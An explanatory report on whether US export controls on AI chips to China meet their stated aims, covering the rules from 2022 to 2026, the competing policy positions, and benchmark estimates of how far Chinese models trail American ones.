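# Do US export controls on AI chips achieve their aims?

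## What the controls restrict and what they are meant to achieve

US export controls on AI chips limit which chips and chipmaking machines companies may sell to China without a government licence. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first of these controls in October 2022 and has rewritten them several times since. Officials have stated three main aims: to keep advanced AI away from China's military, to preserve an American lead in computing, and to hold back China's own chip industry. Whether the controls have worked depends a good deal on which aim one considers.

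### What AI chips do, and who makes them

The AI model behind a chatbot is a collection of numbers, often hundreds of billions of them. A computer produces an answer by multiplying and adding those numbers over and over. An AI chip is a processor that does a great many of these multiplications at once, and "compute" usually means the computing power that such chips supply.

Training sets the model's numbers. A computer runs text through the model, measures the error in its predictions and adjusts the numbers slightly, then repeats this across trillions of words. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per number in the model for every token (a word or piece of a word) of text. By that rule, training a model of 100 billion numbers on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴, operations. The H100, a chip that the American company Nvidia introduced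 in 2022, has a rated speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second and reaches perhaps 40% of that in practice. One H100 would need about 475 years to train this model. Ten thousand would need about 17 days, provided the network connecting them is fast enough.

Inference means running the finished model to answer requests. One answer takes very little compute compared with a training run, but a popular service handles millions of requests a day, and models that work through long chains of reasoning use far more compute per request than those that answer immediately. Inference also needs fast memory, because the chip has to fetch the model's weights again for each token it produces. Manufacturers therefore place stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the processor. In *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024), BIS called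 HBM critical to both training and inference at scale.

Because AI chips differ widely in computing power, analysts measure a stock of them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same computing power. Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market, does about 148 trillion operations a second, while the H100 does 989 trillion at the same numerical precision. One H20 therefore counts as about 0.15 H100-equivalents. The unit measures only arithmetic speed. The H20 has faster memory than the H100, so it is better for inference than the 0.15 figure suggests.

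No single country makes all of this. Nvidia and AMD design their chips in the United States, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. Most HBM comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and the American firm Micron is the third-largest supplier. The machines that print, etch, deposit and inspect chips come mainly from American, Japanese and Dutch companies, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the lithography machines that print the finest patterns. In China, Huawei designs AI chips and SMIC manufactures them, but SMIC equipped its factories largely with foreign machines.

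The United States can apply its controls to foreign companies because nearly every stage of chip production uses American tools and software. Under the foreign direct product rule, it claims authority over certain goods made abroad with US technology. A Taiwanese factory that makes a restricted chip for a Chinese customer can therefore need an American licence. In December 2024 BIS extended a similar claim to specified foreign chipmaking machines that contain any American chip.

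### The rules from 2022 to early 2026

BIS announced the first controls on 7 October 2022 in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). They required licences for high-performance chips going to China, for computers containing those chips, and for anything bound for a Chinese supercomputer. Suppliers also needed a licence to equip any factory in China that made logic chips of the 14- or 16-nanometre generation or more advanced, or memory chips beyond set limits. Americans needed a licence to help such factories.

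A licence requirement can amount to a ban or a formality, depending on how officials review applications. BIS adopted a "presumption of denial" for most advanced chips and for factories under Chinese ownership, so applicants could expect a refusal. It reviewed applications for foreign multinationals' factories in China case by case. Some of the largest policy changes after 2025 altered only how officials review applications.

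A year later BIS extended the controls in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), released on 17 October. The new rules took effect a month later. The original test had covered both computing power and how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips, and Nvidia had sold China versions with slower connections. According to the National Association of Manufacturers, in *Commerce Updates Chip-Export Restrictions*, the new test would use computing power alone in order to cover a wider range of chips.

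On 2 December 2024, to address the gaps on the production side, BIS added controls on 24 types of chipmaking equipment, three types of software and HBM. It also added 140 organisations, including chip factories, toolmakers and investment companies, to the Entity List, a register of foreign parties that Americans may not supply without a licence.

The most ambitious rule never took effect. The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in its last days, in January 2025. The rule would have set up a worldwide licensing system with countries in tiers, and controlled the files that hold certain trained models. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) reports that companies and allied governments protested. The Trump administration began to withdraw the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before it was due to take effect. *BIS Rescission of the Biden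 Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (Kirkland & Ellis, 2025) notes that the head of BIS had told enforcement staff not to apply the rule and had promised a replacement.

The government then restricted direct sales further by requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025, but said in July that it would let sales resume. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200, a much more powerful chip, and its equals from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must have a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second and a "total processing performance" (TPP) below 21,000. TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The H100 and H200 both have a TPP of about 15,800 (989 × 16). AMD's MI325X, BIS's other example, has a TPP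 of about 20,900, so the limit is just above the most powerful chip that officials meant to allow.

The conditions on H200 sales are strict on paper. The exporter must certify that American customers will face no delay and that shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half the number shipped to US customers. An independent American laboratory must test samples before export. BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' facilities outside China, so as the January rule was written, a Chinese firm had a better chance of a licence for H200s in Shanghai than for the same chips in its data centre in Malaysia.

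### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Until late 2026, Chinese companies could also use the best American chips without importing them, by renting access over a network to data centres abroad. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces the gap to January 2009, when BIS advised that supplying computing capacity through the cloud fell outside its export regulations. The agency repeated that view in 2014, still without AI clusters in mind. By the mid-2020s, firms such as Megaspeed International had built data centres across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the capacity to large Chinese technology companies, as TechSpot reported in *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026).

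BIS filed a rule against this practice, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), on 16 November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November. Under its central provision, anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or any other country under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these countries, so a Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company counts as Chinese.

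"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, according to Morrison Foerster. That is about 760 H100s, at about 15,800 TPP each. A cluster of that size would need more than seven months for the training run worked out above, so the threshold allows much ordinary business use while covering anything on the scale of a frontier model (one at or near the highest capability yet reached). Data centres that share their workload over a network count as one, and the firm advises operators with several sites to check whether the links between them bring the total above the threshold.

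The provision requires a licence, with applications reviewed case by case, so it is looser than a flat ban. Operators that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which pick products or videos for users of shops and social networks, on the ground that they do not pose the same security threat.

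The rule also requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees an unacceptable risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from this requirement if certain reports are filed. Chinese chip designers now have fewer ways to show a foreign factory that their product is not restricted, which makes it harder for them to work with TSMC, according to TechSpot. Finally, BIS repealed the dormant diffusion rule.

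The rule's authorship was unusual, since BIS (2026) described the rule in its press release as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former State Department official, took this as proof that Commerce had resisted publishing the rule until the White House forced it to, TechSpot reported. If McGuire is right, officials within the government have disagreed about how tight the controls should be.

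### The official aims

The military aim is the oldest and the one officials repeat most. In the first rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), BIS argued that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, speed up military decisions and run autonomous systems, as well as to monitor its own citizens. BIS again gave military modernisation as the reason when it revised the controls in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

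BIS justifies restricting sales to all of China, including shops and universities, by citing "military-civil fusion", the Chinese policy of removing barriers between civilian industry and the armed forces. Older controls generally applied only when a seller knew that a product would serve a forbidden purpose. If civilian and military users share laboratories, suppliers and data, a seller usually cannot know this, so BIS chose to base the controls on the product and its destination.

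Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, described a broader aim three weeks before the first rule. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he said the United States used to follow a "sliding scale", under which staying a couple of generations ahead was enough. For foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, he said, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible". He also cited the technology restrictions on Russia as evidence that export controls could go beyond prevention to harm an adversary and, over time, weaken its forces.

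Those words refer to chips, not to any particular weapon. Taken literally, they mean that any growth in China's computing power is a loss, whoever uses it. Morrison Foerster reads the whole series of rules in roughly this way, as an effort to deny Chinese companies the compute they need for frontier models "for military and civilian purposes". The official texts are more guarded. Even when BIS listed slowing China's development of advanced AI as a primary objective in December 2024, it tied this to AI "that has the potential to change the future of warfare".

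The third aim is to slow Chinese chipmaking. It dates from the start of the controls in 2022, when BIS wrote that the ability to produce such chips within China would be contrary to American interests. In December 2024, BIS listed it as the second of two objectives in its announcement, and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo spoke of impairing China's ability to "indigenize" advanced technology, meaning to replace foreign chips and tools with ones designed and made in China.

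The second Trump administration still describes its aim as US leadership, but it has set a less demanding standard, at least for chips like the H200. BIS justified the January 2026 conditions as ensuring that China's advanced computing capabilities "do not exceed" those of the United States. Any US lead, however small, would meet that standard, so it is closer to the sliding scale that Sullivan rejected than to the goal he replaced it with.

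### A measure for each aim

Judging the military aim requires knowing which chips and models the Chinese armed forces, intelligence services and their suppliers have, and what they can do with them. National totals are a poor guide to this. If the controls cut China's supply of AI chips by 90%, the army would lose nothing as long as it had priority access to the remaining 10% and needed less than that. But if military uses depend on the largest models, a national shortage would hurt the army too, because it would constrain the civilian laboratories that train those models.

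The US lead over China can be measured in relative terms, either as the ratio of the two countries' compute in H100-equivalents or as the number of months by which the best Chinese models trail the best American ones. These two measures can move differently, since a laboratory with fewer chips may use them better. A growing lead does not mean that China has become less dangerous. If American compute triples in a year while Chinese compute doubles, the lead widens, but China still has twice as much compute as before to use for weapons design or cyberattacks.

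China's progress in chipmaking can be measured by the number and quality of the chips its factories produce, and by how much those factories still depend on foreign machines. Rising output would not by itself mean that the controls had failed, because China was spending heavily on its chip industry well before 2022 and output might have risen faster without them. Judging any of the three aims requires estimating what would have happened without the controls. This is especially hard for chipmaking, because the controls may themselves have given Chinese firms a reason to buy from domestic suppliers.

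That possibility puts the aims in conflict. A ban on chip sales protects the American lead by reducing the compute that Chinese laboratories can buy, but it also sends their money to Huawei, which can use it to improve its next chip. Sales of the H200 would do the reverse, adding to Chinese compute now and taking customers from Chinese chipmakers. Renting chips abroad let Chinese companies train on excellent hardware, which reduced the American lead. But the chips stayed outside China, where Washington could put pressure on their owners, and the rent did not fund Chinese chip factories. Controls on chipmaking machines serve the third aim most directly, but they do little about chips that China already has or can still import.

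## The main positions in the debate

The dispute in Washington is about whether Chinese buyers other than the army, from Alibaba to university laboratories, should be able to buy advanced American AI chips, and what happens when American companies stop supplying them. Almost nobody argues that the army should be able to buy the best ones. Supporters of denial want to withhold advanced chips and chipmaking machines so that China has less compute, while supporters of dependence want to sell it somewhat weaker chips so that it keeps relying on American technology. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis by the research firm Rhodium Group, places the AI developer Anthropic and many "tech hawks" among the supporters of denial, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and other "tech influencers" among the supporters of dependence.

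Two other positions fit neither camp. Some analysts think broad controls are worthwhile only if very powerful AI is close, and that controls should otherwise cover little beyond military users. Others think the controls are dangerous because they push the United States and China towards conflict.

### Denial

The fullest recent case for denial is Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026. It describes two versions of the year 2028. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese models and the lead is growing. In the other, China is only a few months behind and has adopted AI faster across its economy and armed forces. Anthropic thinks American chip policy, more than anything else, will decide which one happens.

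The argument starts from Anthropic's expectation that AI will reach the level of a "country of geniuses in a data center" by 2028. A government with such systems could find holes in foreign networks, speed up weapons research and automate surveillance. Authoritarian rulers have always needed large numbers of people to watch and punish everyone else, and Anthropic fears that AI will remove this limit. If so, a lead of a year or two at the right moment matters a great deal.

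Anthropic then argues that compute decides who leads, because most past improvement in AI came from using more of it and developers also need it to serve customers. A common objection is that scarcity will force Chinese developers to find more efficient methods. Anthropic replies that such methods let developers do more with their compute but do not replace it. If a new technique halves the compute needed to train a given model and both countries learn of it, each can do twice as much with its chips, and the ratio between them stays the same. Finding such techniques also requires compute for many experiments. As AI models take over more of this research, the developer with more chips should pull further ahead.

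Anthropic's head of national security, Tarun Chhabra, told a Senate subcommittee in *Statement for the Record* (2025) that China had plenty of talented researchers and had added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times the American figure. He said the one thing it seriously lacked was the ability to make enough AI chips. He therefore called access to chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China catch up.

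Anthropic thinks China will not be able to make the chips itself soon enough to matter. It cites an analysis of company plans, which found that Huawei would produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Chinese factories cannot buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, and China cannot yet make high-bandwidth memory at scale.

In May 2026 Anthropic said the American lead was "at least several months". That is a small lead if compute matters this much and China has so little of it. Anthropic attributes the small gap to chip smuggling, Chinese companies' rental of American chips in data centres abroad, and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a more capable one. According to Anthropic, Chinese developers open thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. Anthropic wants the government to stop all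 of these practices, tighten the controls on chipmaking equipment, and promote exports of American AI. The remote-access rule of November 2026 has since met part of this request.

Supporters of denial think the controls can succeed without stopping every chip. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, describes the aim as slowing and shrinking Chinese progress. Its *Why Export Controls Work* (2025) argues that smuggled chips come in small, irregular batches at high prices, which makes it hard to assemble the large, uniform clusters that training requires. On this view, a black market is a sign that the controls are limiting China's access to chips, because buyers would not pay a smuggler's markup for chips they could easily buy legally.

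Anthropic also argues for the controls on safety grounds. When two countries are nearly level in AI, developers feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. A comfortable lead would give American developers time to be careful and give Washington a stronger position in talks with Beijing. Rhodium Group extends the argument, reasoning that if AI is dangerous enough that American developers should limit their own speed, they can realistically do so only if China slows down too.

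The Institute for Progress, a nonpartisan innovation policy research organisation, takes the same position, and its director of emerging technology policy, Fist (2025), testified to a House committee about the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In Congress, denial has support from both parties. The House voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 for a bill to restrict remote access, though the Senate had not passed it by May. When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, wanted the door to advanced chips "slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026). The committee's senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, accused Huang of putting national security at risk for profit. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) expect more legislation to follow.

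Anthropic has a commercial stake in the outcome. It competes with Chinese developers, some of which offer cheaper models or publish them for anyone to download, and the policies it recommends would leave those competitors with fewer chips and less access to Anthropic's models. It also needs AI chips, which are scarce, and chips that Nvidia cannot sell in China may become available to American developers. But the company has given up some business for its position by refusing, since September 2025, to serve companies anywhere that are majority-owned by Chinese entities.

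### Dependence

Supporters of dependence worry most that a ban on American chips sends money to Huawei. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), another Washington think tank, made this case in *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* in the spring of 2025, soon after the government restricted the H20. ITIF argues that the controls give Chinese chipmakers both a reason to replace American suppliers and a market in which to do it. TSMC used to make Huawei's Ascend 910 chip in Taiwan. After American restrictions, Huawei moved production to mainland China, where by 2022 it was making a slightly better version, and it had two more versions on the way when ITIF wrote.

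ITIF thinks China's goal is to make chips good enough to replace imports, not the best in the world. Analysts it cites expected Huawei's next chip to cost 60–70% as much as an Nvidia H100. China's government also funds the chip industry heavily, including through a 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion) fund in 2024. A protected home market would then give Huawei the scale to compete abroad.

The same lost sales weaken American companies. Designing a new generation of chips is very expensive, and companies fund it with earnings from the current one. ITIF argues that the American market alone is too small to sustain this, so firms shut out of China will have less to spend on research. Nvidia reported a $5.5 billion loss from the H20 restriction alone. If the American lead in chips depends on research funded by worldwide sales, controls meant to protect that lead will eventually shrink it.

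Another argument is that continuing to sell chips to China preserves US leverage. Developers who use Nvidia's chips write much of their code for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and moving to Huawei's chips means reworking that code and retraining engineers. The United States could threaten to cut these developers off only while they still use Nvidia's chips. Rhodium Group describes this as a bet that China's dependency will "translate into strategic leverage".

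A policy of keeping China dependent on American chips can still limit which chips it gets. In his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) for the December hearing, Huang set out the principles that the world's AI infrastructure should be built on American technology and that the United States should get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country. He added that open models, which anyone can download and examine, are important to American innovation. The first two principles are compatible only if other countries, including China, get older American chips or fewer of them. Mollman and Feldman (2026) reported for Newsweek, in *Jensen Huang hearing*, that Huang argued at the hearing that older generations of American technology should be free to compete abroad if the government allows it. Senator Katie Britt, a Republican, called this "totally unacceptable".

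Huang's case also depends on how fast AI will change. Rhodium Group reports that he and his allies play down recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, as one more step in normal development. If they are right, there is no short period in which a lead would decide the contest. The contest would last decades, and it would make sense to give up some advantage now to keep Huawei small in ten years.

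Supporters of denial think China's government will never allow this dependence to last. FDD expects Chinese companies to stockpile American chips and learn from them while they develop replacements. Chhabra compares the result to the competition over 5G mobile networks, where he says Western suppliers filled the gaps in China's technology until Chinese companies were strong enough to push them out.

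Nvidia sells the chips, so it gains directly from any loosening of the controls. The federal government has a financial interest too. When President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, he said that 25% of the proceeds would go to the United States, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). A White House spokesperson told Newsweek a year later that America's "most advanced chips" must go to American innovators, which does not rule out selling less advanced ones to China.

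By then, Huang was in a weak position to make his case. For years he had given assurances that nobody was diverting Nvidia's chips to China and that China was not using American chips to train its weapons (CBS News, *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips*). At the Senate hearing he conceded publicly for the first time that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He maintained that Nvidia had followed the law, and a Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or the company. The month before, Nvidia had removed him after reports of affairs, including one with an executive at Megaspeed, the data-centre company under investigation for diverting chips, and then reinstated him. David Sacks, a technology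 adviser to Trump, sided with Huang and presented the removal as a victory for Anthropic's "safetyist" allies, Rhodium Group reports.

### Narrow controls

A third group thinks the strictness of the controls should depend on how soon very powerful AI will arrive. Brookings' February 2026 commentary *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* argues this by weighing the drawbacks of controls against the value of delay.

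The costs of the controls are fairly certain. American companies lose the top end of the world's largest chip market, and Chinese chips replace theirs. In return, the United States gains time, and the value of that time depends heavily on how AI develops. A two-year delay for China could outweigh almost any commercial loss if superintelligence (AI that greatly surpasses people at all mental tasks) arrives during those two years and gives its owner a permanent advantage. If AI instead improves gradually over several decades, China will get every capability two years late, which is still a benefit to the United States but may not justify handing a large market to Huawei.

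Some of the strongest supporters of denial accept this framing. Brookings cited an article in *Foreign Affairs* in which Jake Sullivan, by then out of office, and Tal Feldman asked whether AI would accelerate towards superintelligence or "plateau for an extended period". If it accelerates, they argued, the United States should tighten controls on every layer of the chip supply chain "to the limits of enforceability". Brookings applied the same test but reached the opposite answer because it thought progress had levelled off. It argued that larger models were bringing only modest gains and that customers increasingly chose between models on price. Meanwhile, Chinese companies had produced capable models despite the controls, including one that Brookings said relied entirely on Chinese chips.

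The claim of a plateau has not held up. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to a model called Mythos Preview, and with its help the Firefox browser's developers fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. By December, Rhodium Group thought that AI able to build its successors without human help might be getting close. Even if its forecast is wrong, the Brookings argument still implies that someone who now expects superintelligence soon should favour strict controls.

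Some people may expect fast progress and still favour narrow controls, because they doubt that having the best model will decide the competition. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* grants that the United States would have the decisive advantage if the competition depended only on compute and the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people. But it finds that Chinese policymakers and companies are more concerned with making models efficient and getting them used across the economy. A shortage of the very best chips might do less harm to that effort than to a race to AGI.

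Among the proposals for narrow controls, the Brookings commentary accepts conditional sales of the H200, while ITIF would keep two kinds of restriction. ITIF thinks the government is right to stop American companies from selling advanced AI technology to the Chinese military, and it praises the Biden administration for persuading Japan and the Netherlands to restrict advanced chipmaking equipment. "It's much easier to control the fishing rod than the fish," it argues. Only a few companies make the most advanced machines, and China would need years to copy them, whereas chips are small, numerous and easy to resell. ITIF therefore agrees with Nvidia on chips and partly with Anthropic on chipmaking equipment.

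### Controls as a source of danger

The remaining position concerns the controls' effect on relations between the two governments. Alvin Graylin, a technology entrepreneur, and Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, have argued that an AI arms race between the United States and China has many losers and no winner. Triolo developed this argument in *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review in mid-2025.

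Triolo begins with the idea, now widespread in Washington, that the first country to build AGI will gain a "decisive strategic advantage" over every other. The export controls act on this idea by trying to stop China from getting there first, and Beijing can see this. If Chinese leaders come to share the belief, they must regard an American company on the verge of AGI as a national security threat, and American leaders must regard a Chinese one the same way.

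Neither the United States nor China can tell how close the other is to AGI, because the term has no agreed definition and the most advanced work is increasingly secret. A government that fears it is about to lose might attack the other's data centres, with software or missiles, before it is sure that it needs to. Taiwan makes the problem worse because TSMC manufactures the most advanced American-designed chips there. Triolo argues that if Beijing believed American companies were nearing AGI with chips from Taiwan, it might move against the island when it would not otherwise have considered it. In this argument, the danger comes from what each government believes about the other, so it would exist even if AGI were far off or gave no decisive advantage.

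Triolo's other main concern is safety. He thinks the controls have blocked progress towards international rules on AI, which cannot work without China because it has some of the world's leading developers. Britain began a series of meetings on AI safety in 2023, and several countries set up institutes to test advanced models. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, China introduced its own network of safety organisations. Triolo fears that American efforts to contain China could wreck this work. He points out that Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive and a strong supporter of the controls, warned in 2017 that a race between the two countries could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes".

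He also doubts that the benefits are large enough to justify these risks. He argues that the companies building China's most advanced models are civilian, with few or no links to the military, and that Huawei and DeepSeek have shown how hard it is to slow them down. China has retaliated by restricting critical minerals and rare earths. He estimates the cost to the chip industry, including Nvidia, ASML and Samsung, at hundreds of billions of dollars.

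Chinese officials have an interest in arguing that the controls are futile, because China would get more chips if Washington accepted the argument. Anthropic observes that the people in China who make this argument seem to be mostly officials and state media, and suspects that they hope to influence American policy. It contrasts them with executives at Chinese AI companies, who complain that they can't get enough compute.

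### The factual questions that divide them

Both Anthropic and Triolo want the two countries to talk about AI safety, and both think the pressure of a close race makes developers careless. Anthropic concludes that the United States should get far enough ahead to remove that pressure, while Triolo thinks the attempt to get ahead creates it. In much of the wider debate, too, people with similar goals expect different outcomes.

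Rhodium Group notes that the hawks give up revenue from China, while their opponents give up tighter control in the hope of influence later. It adds that both sides play down the drawbacks of the approach they prefer. The table lists the questions on which evidence could show either side to be wrong.

| Question | What supporters of denial expect | What their opponents expect |
|---|---|---|
| Does compute decide who has the best models? | Chinese models will fall 12 to 24 months behind once the leaks close. | Narrow controls: Chinese developers will stay close through efficiency, and wide use of AI will matter as much as the best model. |
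| Can China make enough AI chips? | No. Huawei's output will shrink relative to Nvidia's, for want of machines and memory. | Dependence: Chinese chips will soon be good enough, and cheap enough, to replace American ones. |
| Did the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking? | No. China's drive for self-sufficiency began by 2014, and the controls have made it harder. | Dependence: yes. They gave Huawei customers, money and a reason to hurry. |
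| Would chip sales keep China dependent? | No. China will buy only until it can do without. | Dependence: yes. Developers will stay with American chips and software, which gives Washington leverage. |
| Do lost sales weaken American chip companies? | Very little. Demand elsewhere is enough to pay for research. | Dependence: yes. Lower revenue means less research and a smaller lead. |
| Is very powerful AI close? | Yes, perhaps by 2028, so a short lead could be decisive. | Narrow controls: if it is not, broad controls cost more than they gain. Dependence: AI will develop gradually. |
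| Do broad controls hold back China's military? | Yes. The military uses commercial models, so a national shortage of compute affects it. | Narrow controls: rules aimed at military users are enough. Controls as a danger: the leading developers do mainly civilian work. |
| How does an American lead affect safety and the risk of war? | It gives developers time for caution, deters aggression and strengthens Washington's hand in talks. | Controls as a danger: the pursuit of a lead blocks agreement and could provoke an attack, including on Taiwan. |

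## How far Chinese models lag and how much the controls explain

Most estimates made during 2026 put Chinese models four to eight months behind American ones. The controls probably account for part of that gap, but how large a part depends on how many chips Chinese companies would otherwise have bought. Supporters of denying China AI chips expect the gap to reach 12 to 24 months once the leaks in the controls are closed.

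### How testers measure the gap

When analysts say that Chinese models are six months behind, they usually mean that the best Chinese model now performs about as well as the best American model did six months ago. No single benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with scored answers) covers everything that models can do, so analysts need a common scale to compare them. One is Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score.

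According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier of its ECI since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of 4 to 14. The index uses item response theory, a method from exam design. In its simplest form, every model has an ability θ, every task has a difficulty δ, and the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. Epoch fits the abilities and difficulties to all the recorded scores at once, so analysts can compare models that took different tests. Tests that every model passes barely affect the ranking. Epoch sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

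The Commerce Department's testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), applies a similar method to cyber skills, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. In May 2026, CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind. CAISI's scores imply that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has about a 93% chance of solving a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving.

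DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of only two months. The difference from CAISI's estimate comes mostly from the choice of tests. In one mathematics competition, DeepSeek's model scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%, which left little room for a gap. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another language, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can choose which public benchmarks to report and can train for them, but they can't easily train for a private one. CAISI also committed to its list of benchmarks before it knew the results. It belongs to the same department as BIS, which might be a reason for caution, but its estimate is close to Epoch's average.

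The gap seems to have narrowed over the next two months. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June, performed about as well as an American model from the previous December, and on cyber tasks about as well as one from February. Import AI (2026) reported a similar trend in cyber skills from Britain's AI Security Institute, which found that leading open-weight (downloadable) models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

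News reports often give the gap as a percentage instead. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) gave Stanford University's figure of 2.7%. ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cited Bloomberg Intelligence, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3% in October. A small percentage can still mean a large difference in ability. The ECI, for example, has no natural zero, so a model at 155 is "3% behind" one at 160 only because of where Epoch chose to start the scale. At the usual rate of progress, those five points take about four months to gain.

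### Kimi K3

The Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers set during training), which made it by far the largest open-weight model. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks. K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's week-old GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the American lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks".

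In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) found that the measured lag of the Chinese model K3 depended on the index. K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, a popular ranking, and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI. Agentic tasks and short coding problems, K3's strengths, make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. The ECI also reflects areas such as advanced mathematics, in which K3 was still behind a seven-month-old American model.

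The ECI estimate was rough. K3's preliminary score was 155.5, with a 90% confidence interval from 153.9 to 158.2. Epoch AI calculates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so that interval spans nearly four months of progress.

K3 was clearly behind the best American models in cyber tests. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether models could exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The strongest American models took full control in 20 cases on average, while K3 did so in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. UK AISI and CAISI ran only a few of their usual tests, all on cyber skills, because of the way Moonshot hosted K3.

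These lags all measure how long ago American models reached the level Chinese models have now. The time China will need to reach the current American level is usually longer. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from April 2026, was well above K3. From past trends, scaling01 projected that Chinese developers would match it between late December 2026 and March 2027, roughly 9 to 11 months after its release. The two measures diverge when American models improve suddenly. Epoch AI found that open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, but their scores have trailed by 8 points, which would take about seven months to gain at the usual rate.

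In July, American companies also had stronger models that they had not yet released, so K3 looked closer to the frontier than it was. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that by November Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174 on the ECI, more than 18 points above K3's preliminary score. Newer Chinese models had also come out by then, though.

Estimates from the autumn still disagree. In a joint report in November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on China rejected the assumption that Chinese models were safely six months behind in cybersecurity. They cited an American developer's finding that a new model from the Chinese company Z.ai could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which was only five months older. Building exploits is just one important skill, and on a broader cyber index, Mantell and Stewart (2026),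 in *The Epoch Brief*, put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in late November that the gap could reach nine months, citing the export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

### Why the gap alone proves little

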